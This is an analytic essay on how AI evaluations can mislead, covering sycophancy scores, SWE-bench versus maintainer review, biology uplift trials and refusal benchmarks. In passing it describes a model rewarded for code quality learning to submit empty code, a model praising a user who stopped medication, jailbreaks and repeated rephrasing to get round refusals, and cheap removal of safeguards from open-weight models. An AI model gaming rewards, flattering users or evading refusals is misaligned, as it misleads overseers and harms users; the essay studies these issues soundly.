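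OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. This is a sensible way to reduce flattery, but it brings back a version of the April problem. If the same kind of scoring also produced the test results, a model could score well by avoiding the flattery the scorer detects while still agreeing with people in subtler ways. OpenAI does not explain in the card how separate the training and test scoring were.

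At that point the company still lacked a reliable benchmark for *emotional reliance*, an unhealthy attachment to or dependence on the chatbot. In October 2025 it announced in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that it was adding this property, along with mental health emergencies other than suicide, to its standard safety tests. It published the first scores in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), and more followed in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). The scores below are the share of replies that kept to OpenAI's policies, with the earlier model first:

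| Models compared | Emotional reliance | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August and October 2025 versions | 0.507 → 0.976 | 0.273 → 0.926 |
| GPT-5 (October) and GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.986 → 0.945 | 0.944 → 0.883 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.995 → 0.963 | 1.000 → 0.999 |

The first row gives scores that OpenAI did not have when it launched GPT-5, because it ran these tests on the August version only afterwards. The improvement is probably real, but its size is hard to interpret. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which lowers the older model's score. The August version also scored 0.507 for emotional reliance in the October report and 0.688 in the November one, so either the tests changed or their results are unstable. The third row uses a different method, in which a simulated user keeps a conversation going and evaluators check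 every reply.

In *GPT-5.1 system card addendum*, Willison complains that OpenAI reveals almost nothing about what these benchmarks test beyond the names of the categories. The GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 Instant reports also omit the sycophancy score. OpenAI may still calculate it, but outside readers can't tell from those reports whether sycophancy, the fault that caused the April rollback, has stayed low.

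GPT-5.1 Instant was an early test of whether OpenAI would apply its rule. OpenAI described the model's decline on emotional reliance as slight, though the share of replies that broke the policy rose from 1.4% to 5.5%. A/B data also pointed to a decline, with low statistical confidence. OpenAI launched the model anyway, noting that it still did better than the August version of GPT-5. OpenAI was also under commercial pressure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT had told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Their report doesn't show that this goal affected the GPT-5.1 decision.

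A harder case came in August 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that an updated ChatGPT model did worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, by a statistically significant margin. The company released the model because tests with real users had not shown an increase in undesirable replies, and said it would investigate why the two kinds of test disagreed. This was a better argument than the one in April 2025, since the company was now looking for harmful replies in real use and not only for approval. The simulated conversations are also deliberately extreme.

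But rare harms are difficult to find in a small A/B test, as OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-5.1 report. Suppose 0.15% of users develop an unhealthy attachment to a chatbot and each version goes to 10,000 people. About 15 users of the old version would develop one. If the new version raised the rate by a third, about 20 of its users would, and that difference is smaller than its standard error. A test of this size could easily miss the increase, so seeing no increase is a weak reason to set aside a clear offline result.

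OpenAI has made some behavioural tests binding. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model had to pass new alignment evaluations, which check whether it behaves as intended, before staff could use it internally. Astra also did better than its predecessor on emotional reliance among users under 18. These are formal evaluations, though, and there is no clear public example of OpenAI stopping a launch because its testers disliked a model that users liked. Such a decision could easily go unreported, because OpenAI writes system cards for the models it releases.

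## Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

The thumbs-up ratings that misled OpenAI depended on what users enjoyed reading. Software tests don't have this weakness because they check only whether a program produces the expected output, so AI developers rely heavily on them to measure how well their systems write code. But the people who run a software project may still reject a change that passes every test.

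### How SWE-bench Verified scores a change

SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem began as an *issue*, a report of a bug or a request for a feature. A developer then proposed a change to the code, known as a *pull request*, and the project's *maintainers*, who decide what goes into it, merged the change into the main code. The benchmark gives the issue and the old code to a coding agent, which is a language model that can open files, run commands and edit code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the scoring works:

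1. The agent submits a change without seeing the tests.
2. A program applies the change and runs two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and passes once someone has fixed the issue. The other passes both before and after the fix, so a failure there means that the change has broken something else.
3. The change counts as a success only if it passes every test.

In 2024 OpenAI had experienced engineers review 1,699 of these problems and kept 500 that seemed fair. These 500 make up SWE-bench Verified, and a model's score is the percentage it solves.

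The tests check how the code behaves, but not whether it is readable, has its own documentation and tests, or follows the project's conventions. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes a typical case in its August 2025 *Research Update*. An agent had to write a function that cuts up text without splitting an emoji in half. Its code passed all the tests, but it was longer than the human version, repeated unnecessary checks, didn't use the project's existing function for counting characters, and lacked adequate tests and documentation.

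Some of these faults matter only later. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a maintainer wanted every warning in a program to go through one new function. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the function and printed the remaining lines directly. The user sees the same text either way. But if someone later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line will reach the file.

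### METR's first comparison

In the August 2025 study, METR compared automated scoring with holistic review on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The issues had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, passed the tests in 38% of its runs, with a margin of error of 19 points either way. METR's staff then read one submission for each of 15 issues and judged whether the project could merge it without substantial extra work. None of the 15 was good enough, including the four that had passed the tests. The staff found these faults:

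| Fault | Failed the tests (11) | Passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function wrong or missing | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Apart from the first row, the two groups look much alike. In this small sample, METR could infer almost nothing from a passing test result about whether the rest of the work was done. The staff estimated that the four passing changes would take an average of 26 minutes each to repair, about a third of the time the original developers had needed for the whole job. An agent that leaves a third of the work undone may still be useful, but a developer also has to read its code and find the faults.

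Four passing changes are too few to estimate an acceptance rate. Even if half of all such changes were acceptable, a reviewer who looked at four would find none fit to merge about 6% of the time. The reviewers were also METR staff, who knew that an AI had written the code, and the two projects have unusually high standards.

### Real maintainers and a human baseline

METR dealt with most of these problems in a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four active maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (PRs). Five models wrote them, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. For the main comparison, METR used the 265 pull requests that passed the tests and assumed that maintainers would have rejected every pull request that failed.

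METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each change. They could accept it or request revisions, as they normally do. METR made the review more lenient by asking them to overlook missing tests, a fault that all four passing changes in the first study had shared.

Maintainers don't always agree about what is good enough, so some refusals reflect the reviewer more than the code. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes, which were the original fixes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%:

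$$\text{adjusted rate} = \frac{\text{share accepted}}{0.68}, \qquad \frac{0.34}{0.68} = 0.50$$

If maintainers accept a model's changes for 34% of issues, its adjusted rate is 50%, because that is half the rate at which they accepted the human fixes. The test scores need no adjustment, since every human fix passes the tests. If the model passes the tests on 70% of issues, the gap between its test score and its acceptance rate is 36 points before adjustment and 20 points after.

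Across the five models, the raw gap averaged 34.9 percentage points and the adjusted gap averaged 24.2, with a standard error of 2.7. So the maintainers' general strictness accounts for almost a third of the raw gap. Even after the adjustment, METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

The adjustment is uncertain because it rests on only 47 human changes. The true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, so an acceptance rate of 34% could mean an adjusted rate anywhere from 42% to 62%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. Some maintainers may also have recognised fixes that were already in their own projects and approved them more readily. In that case the fair baseline would be lower than 68%, and the real gap smaller. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) presents a newer benchmark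 and deals with harsh standards differently. It puts the reference solution to each task through the same quality review as the agents' work, and discards the task if the reference solution fails.

The maintainers rejected some changes for breaking other code or not fixing the issue, even though the tests had passed, so the gap isn't only about style. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a change as a success if a maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human changes met this standard, but the models' scores were still roughly half their test scores.

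The evidence on the trend is much weaker. The models' adjusted acceptance rate rose by 9.6 points a year less than their test scores, but this difference is not significant at the 5% level (standard error 5.5). When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, the acceptance rate rose faster than the test scores.

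In METR's study, each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would usually revise a change after the first review. METR doesn't claim that the models are fundamentally unable to write acceptable code, and thinks that better prompting could remove many of the faults. It still considers benchmarks useful for comparing models, but objects to reading a score of 60% as meaning that a model can resolve 60% of real issues.

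A merge is only a proxy for good code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines changes by coding agents that were meant to make software faster. Of 30 that maintainers had merged, nine brought no significant improvement or made things worse. The standard for merging also varies with the project. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *Are LLMs not getting better?* says he merges everything his agent writes for a one-person project and fixes problems later, because he works faster that way. METR found its gap in large projects with many contributors, and the gap would probably be smaller for his.

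### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated METR's blinded review with models released in 2026. Several studies of newer models compare tests with other measures of quality, and most find that a gap remains.

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) compare maintainability without relying on reviewers' taste. They removed the bodies of some functions from real projects and had an agent rewrite them, keeping only the rewrites that passed the tests the human original passed. An agent then tried to resolve a further issue, starting from either the rewritten code or the human original. If tests captured everything that matters for later work, the starting point should make no difference.

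The researchers tried this with four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on four benchmarks. Agents resolved fewer issues when they started from agent-written code in 12 of the 16 combinations, more in three, and the same number in one. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points. Each case was run only once, and one benchmark contributed just 16 tasks to the comparison, so any single result could easily be luck, but the overall pattern is harder to dismiss. METR raised the possibility in 2025 that human standards for tidy code might matter less once AI agents do most of the maintenance, but in these experiments the agents themselves had more trouble with agent-written code.

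Most conventional measures of code quality, such as how many paths run through a function, did not explain the difference. Subtler changes in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors predicted it better. This is a reason for caution about *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026), which measured quality with programs that scan code for known kinds of fault. With the same budget for each issue, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved 133 of 300 issues, and Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, solved 108. On the 71 issues that both solved, the scans found no significant difference in quality, and most of the scores were identical. The newer model's code may have been no better, or the scans may have been too coarse to detect an improvement that a maintainer would notice.

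FrontierCode tries to put maintainers' judgement into an automated score. More than 20 open-source developers wrote its 150 tasks and listed the faults that would make them refuse a change. A change with any of these faults scores zero, and the rest are scored on overall quality. Some checks are ordinary tests, and in others a language model applies the maintainer's criteria to the code. Lu and colleagues report that the best model in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

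The score of 13.4% depends heavily on the choice of tasks. The three figures imply that the same model averaged about 87% on the 50 easiest tasks, if its settings were the same throughout. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, made the benchmark and keeps the tasks private to stop models from learning them. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an independent description of a later version, rates the benchmark "Not enough info". FrontierCode shows that 2026 models still break maintainers' rules on difficult tasks, but its scores can't be compared directly with METR's.

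Code that needs repair can still save time. An earlier METR trial found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers in early 2025. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), newer data suggest that more recent models speed developers up. METR no longer considers this kind of trial reliable, because some developers declined to take part or kept some of their work out of the study. It thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the data show.

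### When the tests reject correct work

METR examined changes that had passed the tests, so it mostly found code that the tests should have rejected. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit that started from the failures. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of these problems.

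The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that required one particular solution. In one case, the tests import a function called `get_annotation` from the original developer's solution. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct solution that doesn't use it fails. In another 18.8% of the problems, the tests covered work that wasn't in the description. For example, one developer had fixed three bugs in a single change, and the tests check for all three even though only one is in the description.

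The flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. If none of them could be solved from the description alone, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%. Some models passed the faulty tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in at least one of them its reasoning included details from the project's later release notes, which it had evidently seen in its training data. High scores therefore depended partly on what a model remembered.

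OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a harder one, SWE-bench Pro. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation. Models' scores on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. This audit looked for tests that were too strict and tests that were too lenient. Some tests again required details that the description left out, but engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

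OpenAI benefits if its models' failures are blamed on the benchmark. But the examples it published are easy to check, and retracting its own advice after less than five months did not make it look good.

METR assumed that maintainers would refuse every change that fails the tests. When it checked this on a small scale, it found a wrongly rejected change for only one of 27 issues, and correcting its results for that error rate barely changed them. This finding and the audits' results can both be right, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, where one would expect to find faulty tests, while METR's cases included weaker models failing at ordinary tasks. An agent can also fail an unfair test with code that a maintainer would refuse anyway.

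The two kinds of error need different fixes. If engineers rewrite a test that requires a particular function name, the score will more accurately measure whether the code works, but it still won't show whether anyone would want to maintain it.

### Does training on tests widen the gap?

Developers also use tests to train models. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the reward comes from a program that checks each attempt, such as a set of tests, rather than from people's ratings. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) explains that tests are the usual reward for coding tasks because developers can generate them automatically and run them in huge numbers. Maintainers can't read millions of attempts. METR suggested in 2025 that models trained this way might improve faster at work that a program can score than at work that needs a person's judgement. The multitask model would predict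 this if the two kinds of work compete for the same training.

METR's trend can't settle the question, even if further data confirm it. The oldest model in the March 2026 study had 30 passing changes from 95 issues, and the newest had 63. Suppose maintainers would have accepted half of each model's passing changes. The gap between the test pass rate and the maintainer acceptance rate would then have grown from 16 to 33 percentage points, even though the quality of passing code had stayed the same. A fall in the share of passing changes that maintainers accept would be a better measure of harm from training.

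*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) gives a small piece of direct evidence by comparing training runs that started from the same model. Rewarding only correct code raised the share of issues solved at the first attempt from 35.2% to 39.6%, but a separate score for how precisely the agent verified code rose only from 26.8 to 28.5. When verification was also rewarded, that score reached 38.4 and the share of issues solved rose slightly further, to 40.7%. Verification therefore improved less without its own reward but did not get worse, and rewarding it did not reduce correctness. However, verification is closer to testing than to readability, so the same might not be true of readability.

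*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a systematic review, describes a model that was rewarded only for code quality and learned to submit empty code or comments, which contain no faults to find. Combining the quality reward with tests should prevent this particular failure. METR thought that language model judges might supply such a reward, in which case the gap would be a temporary effect of what developers choose to score. But the review found no well-documented study that had trained a model on a reward for readability and maintainability and then measured both with independent instruments.

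An experiment to decide the question would train several copies of one model with the same amount of computing power, rewarding some only for passing tests and others for code quality as well. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) uses a similar design to compare weak tests with stricter ones as the reward, but it covers only small models and measures only correctness. After training, maintainers would review passing solutions to new issues, mixed with human-written ones, without knowing which copy wrote which solution. The comparison would have to be limited to issues that every copy solved, because a stronger model also solves harder issues, where good code may be harder to write.

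METR's hypothesis would have strong support if maintainers accepted fewer of the passing changes from copies trained on tests alone than from the model before that training. If they accepted just as many, the gap would need another explanation. The simplest explanation is that nobody had told the agents about the project's standards. Testing this would be much easier, since researchers would only need to add those standards to the prompt.

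## Biology tests and what novices can do in a laboratory

When AI developers check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, most of their tests involve no laboratory work, whereas software tests at least run the code they score. The developers give the model written questions, often about why an experiment failed and how to fix it, and compare its score with that of trained biologists.

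Researchers want to know whether a model makes dangerous laboratory work achievable for someone who couldn't otherwise do it. They call this extra ability *uplift*, and much of the concern is about novices, meaning people with little or no laboratory training. A novice using a model still has to think of the right question, recognise a wrong answer, do delicate work by hand, notice when something has gone wrong and keep trying for weeks. A written test that only the model takes measures none of this. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* compares such tests to memorising a driver's manual, which doesn't necessarily predict how well someone drives.

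### 153 novices in a laboratory

An *uplift trial* is more direct, because it compares what people achieve with and without a model's help. Earlier trials in biology laboratories were small, short or both. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest so far, which Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. (This is a different team from the one behind the factory experiment.)

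Researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, so participants had to find their own methods and pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Staff judged each sample without knowing which group it came from.

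The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks, which together model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was a low-risk one that can't reproduce on its own. Four people with AI models completed all three tasks, and so did five people without them. Active Site gives these success rates:

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
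| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, though the one for growing cells comes close (p = 0.059). The AI group also did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

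Because so few people completed the core tasks, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If a novice had a 10% chance of completing a task with the internet alone, the chance with AI added could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 26%.

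The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect from these models, but weak evidence about anything smaller. The researchers calculated that if AI had raised the completion rate for the core tasks from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have detected the increase only 36% of the time. The trial would have needed roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

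The headline result also depends on a few people, as Active Site points out. The AI group had 26 successes on the two hardest core tasks and the other group had 23, but four people in the AI group completed both tasks, compared with five in the other group. If two more people in the AI group who produced the virus had also assembled the DNA, their group would have led by six to five.

### Written scores from the same period

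Most experts had expected AI to help much more. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the results before anyone knew them. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Virologists, who presumably knew the work best, were furthest off, with 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest, with 8% and 16%.

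Written tests had given people good reason to expect a large effect. Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial, notes in an essay for METR (2026) that OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published while the trial was running, reports that every model tested scored above the human average of 40% on 350 such questions.

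The same report has a much less alarming result. OpenAI turned 108 multiple-choice questions about faulty laboratory protocols into questions with written answers, which are harder and more realistic. Every model scored below 42%, the median for 19 scientists with PhDs. Some of the apparent gap between tests and laboratory work may therefore depend on which written test people had in mind.

Novices also fail to draw out some of a model's ability. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology tasks that need no laboratory. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), though the models alone often did better than the novices using them. The tasks differ too much to compare 4.16 directly with the laboratory trial's 1.42, but one would expect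 a smaller figure in the laboratory if people lose some of the help when they turn advice into physical work.

In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model identify what went wrong. People who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group came to see the models as less helpful, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

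### Poor technique or poor advice

One explanation for the result is that novices lacked *tacit knowledge*, practical know-how that is hard to put into words. If this was the main obstacle, better models might not help novices much. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested this explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by examining participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models.

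Before assembling any DNA, participants had to choose the right materials, which they could do entirely on a computer. The trial recorded 56 people in the AI group as requesting the correct materials, but many of them had requested several options, including the correct ones. According to the notebooks, 27 people used the wrong materials in their final attempt and another four used the wrong method. Only 29 people could have succeeded at the practical work, and 12 of them did, a success rate of 41%. Using the original count of 56 gives a rate of 21% and overstates how many people failed at the bench.

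The list of requested materials was a proxy for choosing correctly, and it made participants' lack of manual skill look like a bigger obstacle than it was. The 41% is probably too high for novices in general, since those who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice. They also found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes and handle badly written questions better. This is a reason to expect more uplift from newer models, though it doesn't demonstrate any. Some of the analysts work for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that produces written virology tests, so they have some stake in the view that such tests matter.

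Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), also at SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than people assume. They object that the term covers both manual techniques that take days or weeks to learn and expert judgement that takes years. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. But more than 80% of each group failed at each of the other core tasks, after up to 156 hours in the laboratory.

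### The delay

By the time the paper was published, developers had already replaced the models used in the trial. The last session took place on 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026. Four leading models came out during the trial, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in the month of publication.

A developer can run a written test as soon as a model is ready, but people need weeks to learn laboratory work, however fast the model answers. Righetti says companies usually have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and planning a release, while this trial took a team of four more than a year. He thinks money is a smaller obstacle than finding people who can organise such a study. The trial cost $1.9 million, and he puts the cost of two well-known written biology tests at $0.4 million and $2.9 million.

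Righetti proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year and relying on written tests for the models released in between. This trial took almost eight months from the first session to publication. If a new one started every six months and took equally long, the latest published results would still be about models that were current eight to 14 months earlier. But a series of trials could show, as a single trial can't, whether laboratory success rises with written scores, which would make a new model's score easier to interpret.

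Righetti limits his proposal to releases that a company can at least partly reverse, for instance by tightening the safeguards on a model that people use through its website. It wouldn't work for *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and modify, because the developer couldn't take a model back if a trial later showed it was dangerous. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, says her team found it trivial and cheap to remove the safeguards from such models.

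Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. Some later uplift trials have assessed written plans instead. *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that virology protocols produced with the model's help averaged 4.3 critical failures and that none was complete. The average was 5.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 6.6 for the newer Opus 4.6, so newer models haven't always done better. These trials reflect a person's ability to use a model's advice, but they don't test laboratory work.

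### Acting before there is proof

Developers have to decide on safeguards without waiting for a trial. Under a *precautionary threshold*, a developer adds safeguards once it can no longer rule out a dangerous capability, even if nobody has demonstrated that capability.

Written tests are much better suited to ruling out danger than to proving it. A model that can't answer basic troubleshooting questions is unlikely to help a novice much, so a low score is good evidence of low risk. A high score is weaker evidence of high risk, because a novice who is given correct answers can still fail in the laboratory for many reasons. The tests worked well for ruling out danger while models scored below experts. Most models now outscore experts on many of these tests, so those tests can no longer show that the risk is low.

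When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added stronger protections because improved test results meant it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with a basic scientific education. Opus 4 was later among the models in the laboratory trial, which found no significant uplift. The trial couldn't rule out a moderate effect, so it doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong to be cautious.

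Anthropic's policy now includes a threshold called CB-1. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons with potentially catastrophic effects. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says it is hard to tell with full confidence whether the model passes this threshold, but it applies the corresponding protections. Opus 5 scored 0.59 on a virology test on which experts averaged 0.221. It scored 0.802 and 0.872 on two longer virology tasks, and Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 on these notable.

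All of these were automated tests. Anthropic ran no uplift trials for Opus 5 because it judged that the model was no more capable than its earlier model, Mythos 5. It also argues that once protections are in place, it matters less which side of the threshold a model is on. That is reasonable for a single release, but it gives a company less reason to pay for a better measurement, and the written score could remain the main evidence indefinitely.

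Anthropic treated its CB-1 threshold as reached when it was in doubt, but it is less cautious about CB-2, the higher threshold, which concerns help to well-resourced teams developing novel weapons. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic concludes that the models do not cross CB-2, but calls this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Evidence about novices is little help in judging CB-2. Anthropic judges in its card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model gives limited uplift to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons, but is uncertain how much it might speed up people with existing expertise.

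OpenAI takes precautions partly by restricting who can use a model. It offers GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which it built for biological research, only to trusted organisations, and says it limits access to qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners. OpenAI also tests whether GPT-6 Astra, its general model, refuses when other AI models try to trick it into giving dangerous help, including with biology. Half of the prompts come from an attacker that OpenAI did not use in training. These tests measure whether a safeguard holds, not how much a novice could do with the model if the safeguard failed.

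### How much caution is reasonable?

People who think written scores overstate the danger can cite the trial, in which models that outscored most virologists on written tests made no clear difference to whether participants completed the work. The trial also left out some of the difficulty, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain their own materials. Guerra makes a similar point when she calls getting information from a model one small step on a long pathway. Overestimating the danger also does harm, because filters sometimes block legitimate scientific questions and access rules can exclude researchers who have done nothing wrong.

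By contrast, Brent and McKelvey (2025) concluded in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. The trial is some evidence that this conclusion does not apply to novices in general, but its conditions could have hidden a real effect. Participants had eight weeks, worked alone and were not allowed to study the subject at home. A determined person could take much longer and would have better models.

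After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They counted any outbreak, including one caused by a laboratory accident, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Parry and colleagues report that the median estimate would rise to 0.7% if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. The increase from 0.3% is 0.4 percentage points, or about $4 billion in expected damage for an outbreak costing $1 trillion. Even a one-in-ten chance that current models provide this much uplift would add about $400 million in expected damage. These are rough guesses, and the middle half of the original estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, but they show why a developer might reasonably add safeguards while it still thinks large uplift is unlikely.

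Safeguards also take months to build, so Righetti advises companies to develop them before a trial shows they are needed, and to think in advance about which results would trigger their use. It would be just as useful to decide which results would justify relaxing them. The 2025 trial was too small to justify that, and the forecasters' median prediction for a repeat in 2026 was that only 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. If the forecasters are right, both sides could probably keep their current views after another trial of the same size.

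## What safety benchmarks measure

A written biology test shows whether a model could help someone do something dangerous. To learn whether it would help if asked, evaluators usually send it harmful requests and count how often it refuses. People often read this *refusal rate* as a measure of how safe the model is.

### From "safety" to a number

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) present a widely used set of such requests in *HarmBench*. Safety is too broad to test directly, so they narrowed it to malicious use, and then to whether a model carries out requests that break laws or widely held norms. They had GPT-4 summarise the usage policies of four AI companies, then wrote the requests by hand. Their definition of safety leaves out harm that the user didn't request. The ChatGPT user who had stopped taking medication made no forbidden request, so a model could praise that decision and still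 get a perfect score on HarmBench.

The benchmark has 400 text requests, in categories such as cybercrime, harassment and chemical or biological weapons, and another 110 with images. One asks for a program that secretly records what someone types. The researchers removed or rewrote requests that many people would make for good reasons, such as how to insert DNA into a virus. This makes the scoring fair, since refusing is almost always right. But a model that refused everything would score 100%, so the score doesn't measure whether a model can distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones.

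Suppose model A refuses 99% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 95% and 1%. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, then out of 100,000 requests A will help with one harmful request and refuse 9,990 harmless ones. B will help with five and refuse 999. HarmBench would rank A first, but whether A is better depends on how much damage B's four extra harmful replies could do and how much people needed the 8,991 harmless requests that only B would answer.

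*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) introduced a leaderboard that combines HarmBench with four other benchmarks. One of them, XSTest, partly fills this gap by pairing harmless requests that sound dangerous with unsafe lookalikes, so a model loses points for too much caution as well as too little (Stanford AIMS Lab, *XSTest*).

In the original HarmBench evaluation, researchers wrap requests in *jailbreaks*, methods for getting round a model's refusals, of which they use 16. HELM Safety sends each request directly, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*. The test ends after one reply, whereas a real user could rephrase the request or ask for one innocent-looking part at a time. If a model refuses 98% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has about a one-in-three chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, so the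 chance could be lower for someone who repeats the same words and higher for someone who learns from each refusal.

A grader then turns each reply into a number. Mazeika and colleagues trained a language model to label replies as harmful or not, while HELM Safety has two language models rate each reply on a five-point scale. In the original version, if $c_i$ is 1 when the model complies with attempt $i$ and 0 when it doesn't, the *attack success rate* over $N$ attempts is

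$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i$$

and the refusal rate is one minus this. For most requests, a reply counts as compliance if the model clearly tried to help, even if the program it wrote doesn't work. This is a sensible rule, because otherwise an incompetent model would look safe. But each compliant reply counts the same, whether it is a useless program or detailed advice on making a weapon.

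HELM Safety finally averages its five benchmarks. Future of Life Institute (2025) reports the scores as they stood on 3 November 2025:

| Model | HarmBench | Range on the other four | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.97 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.93–0.99 | 0.91 |
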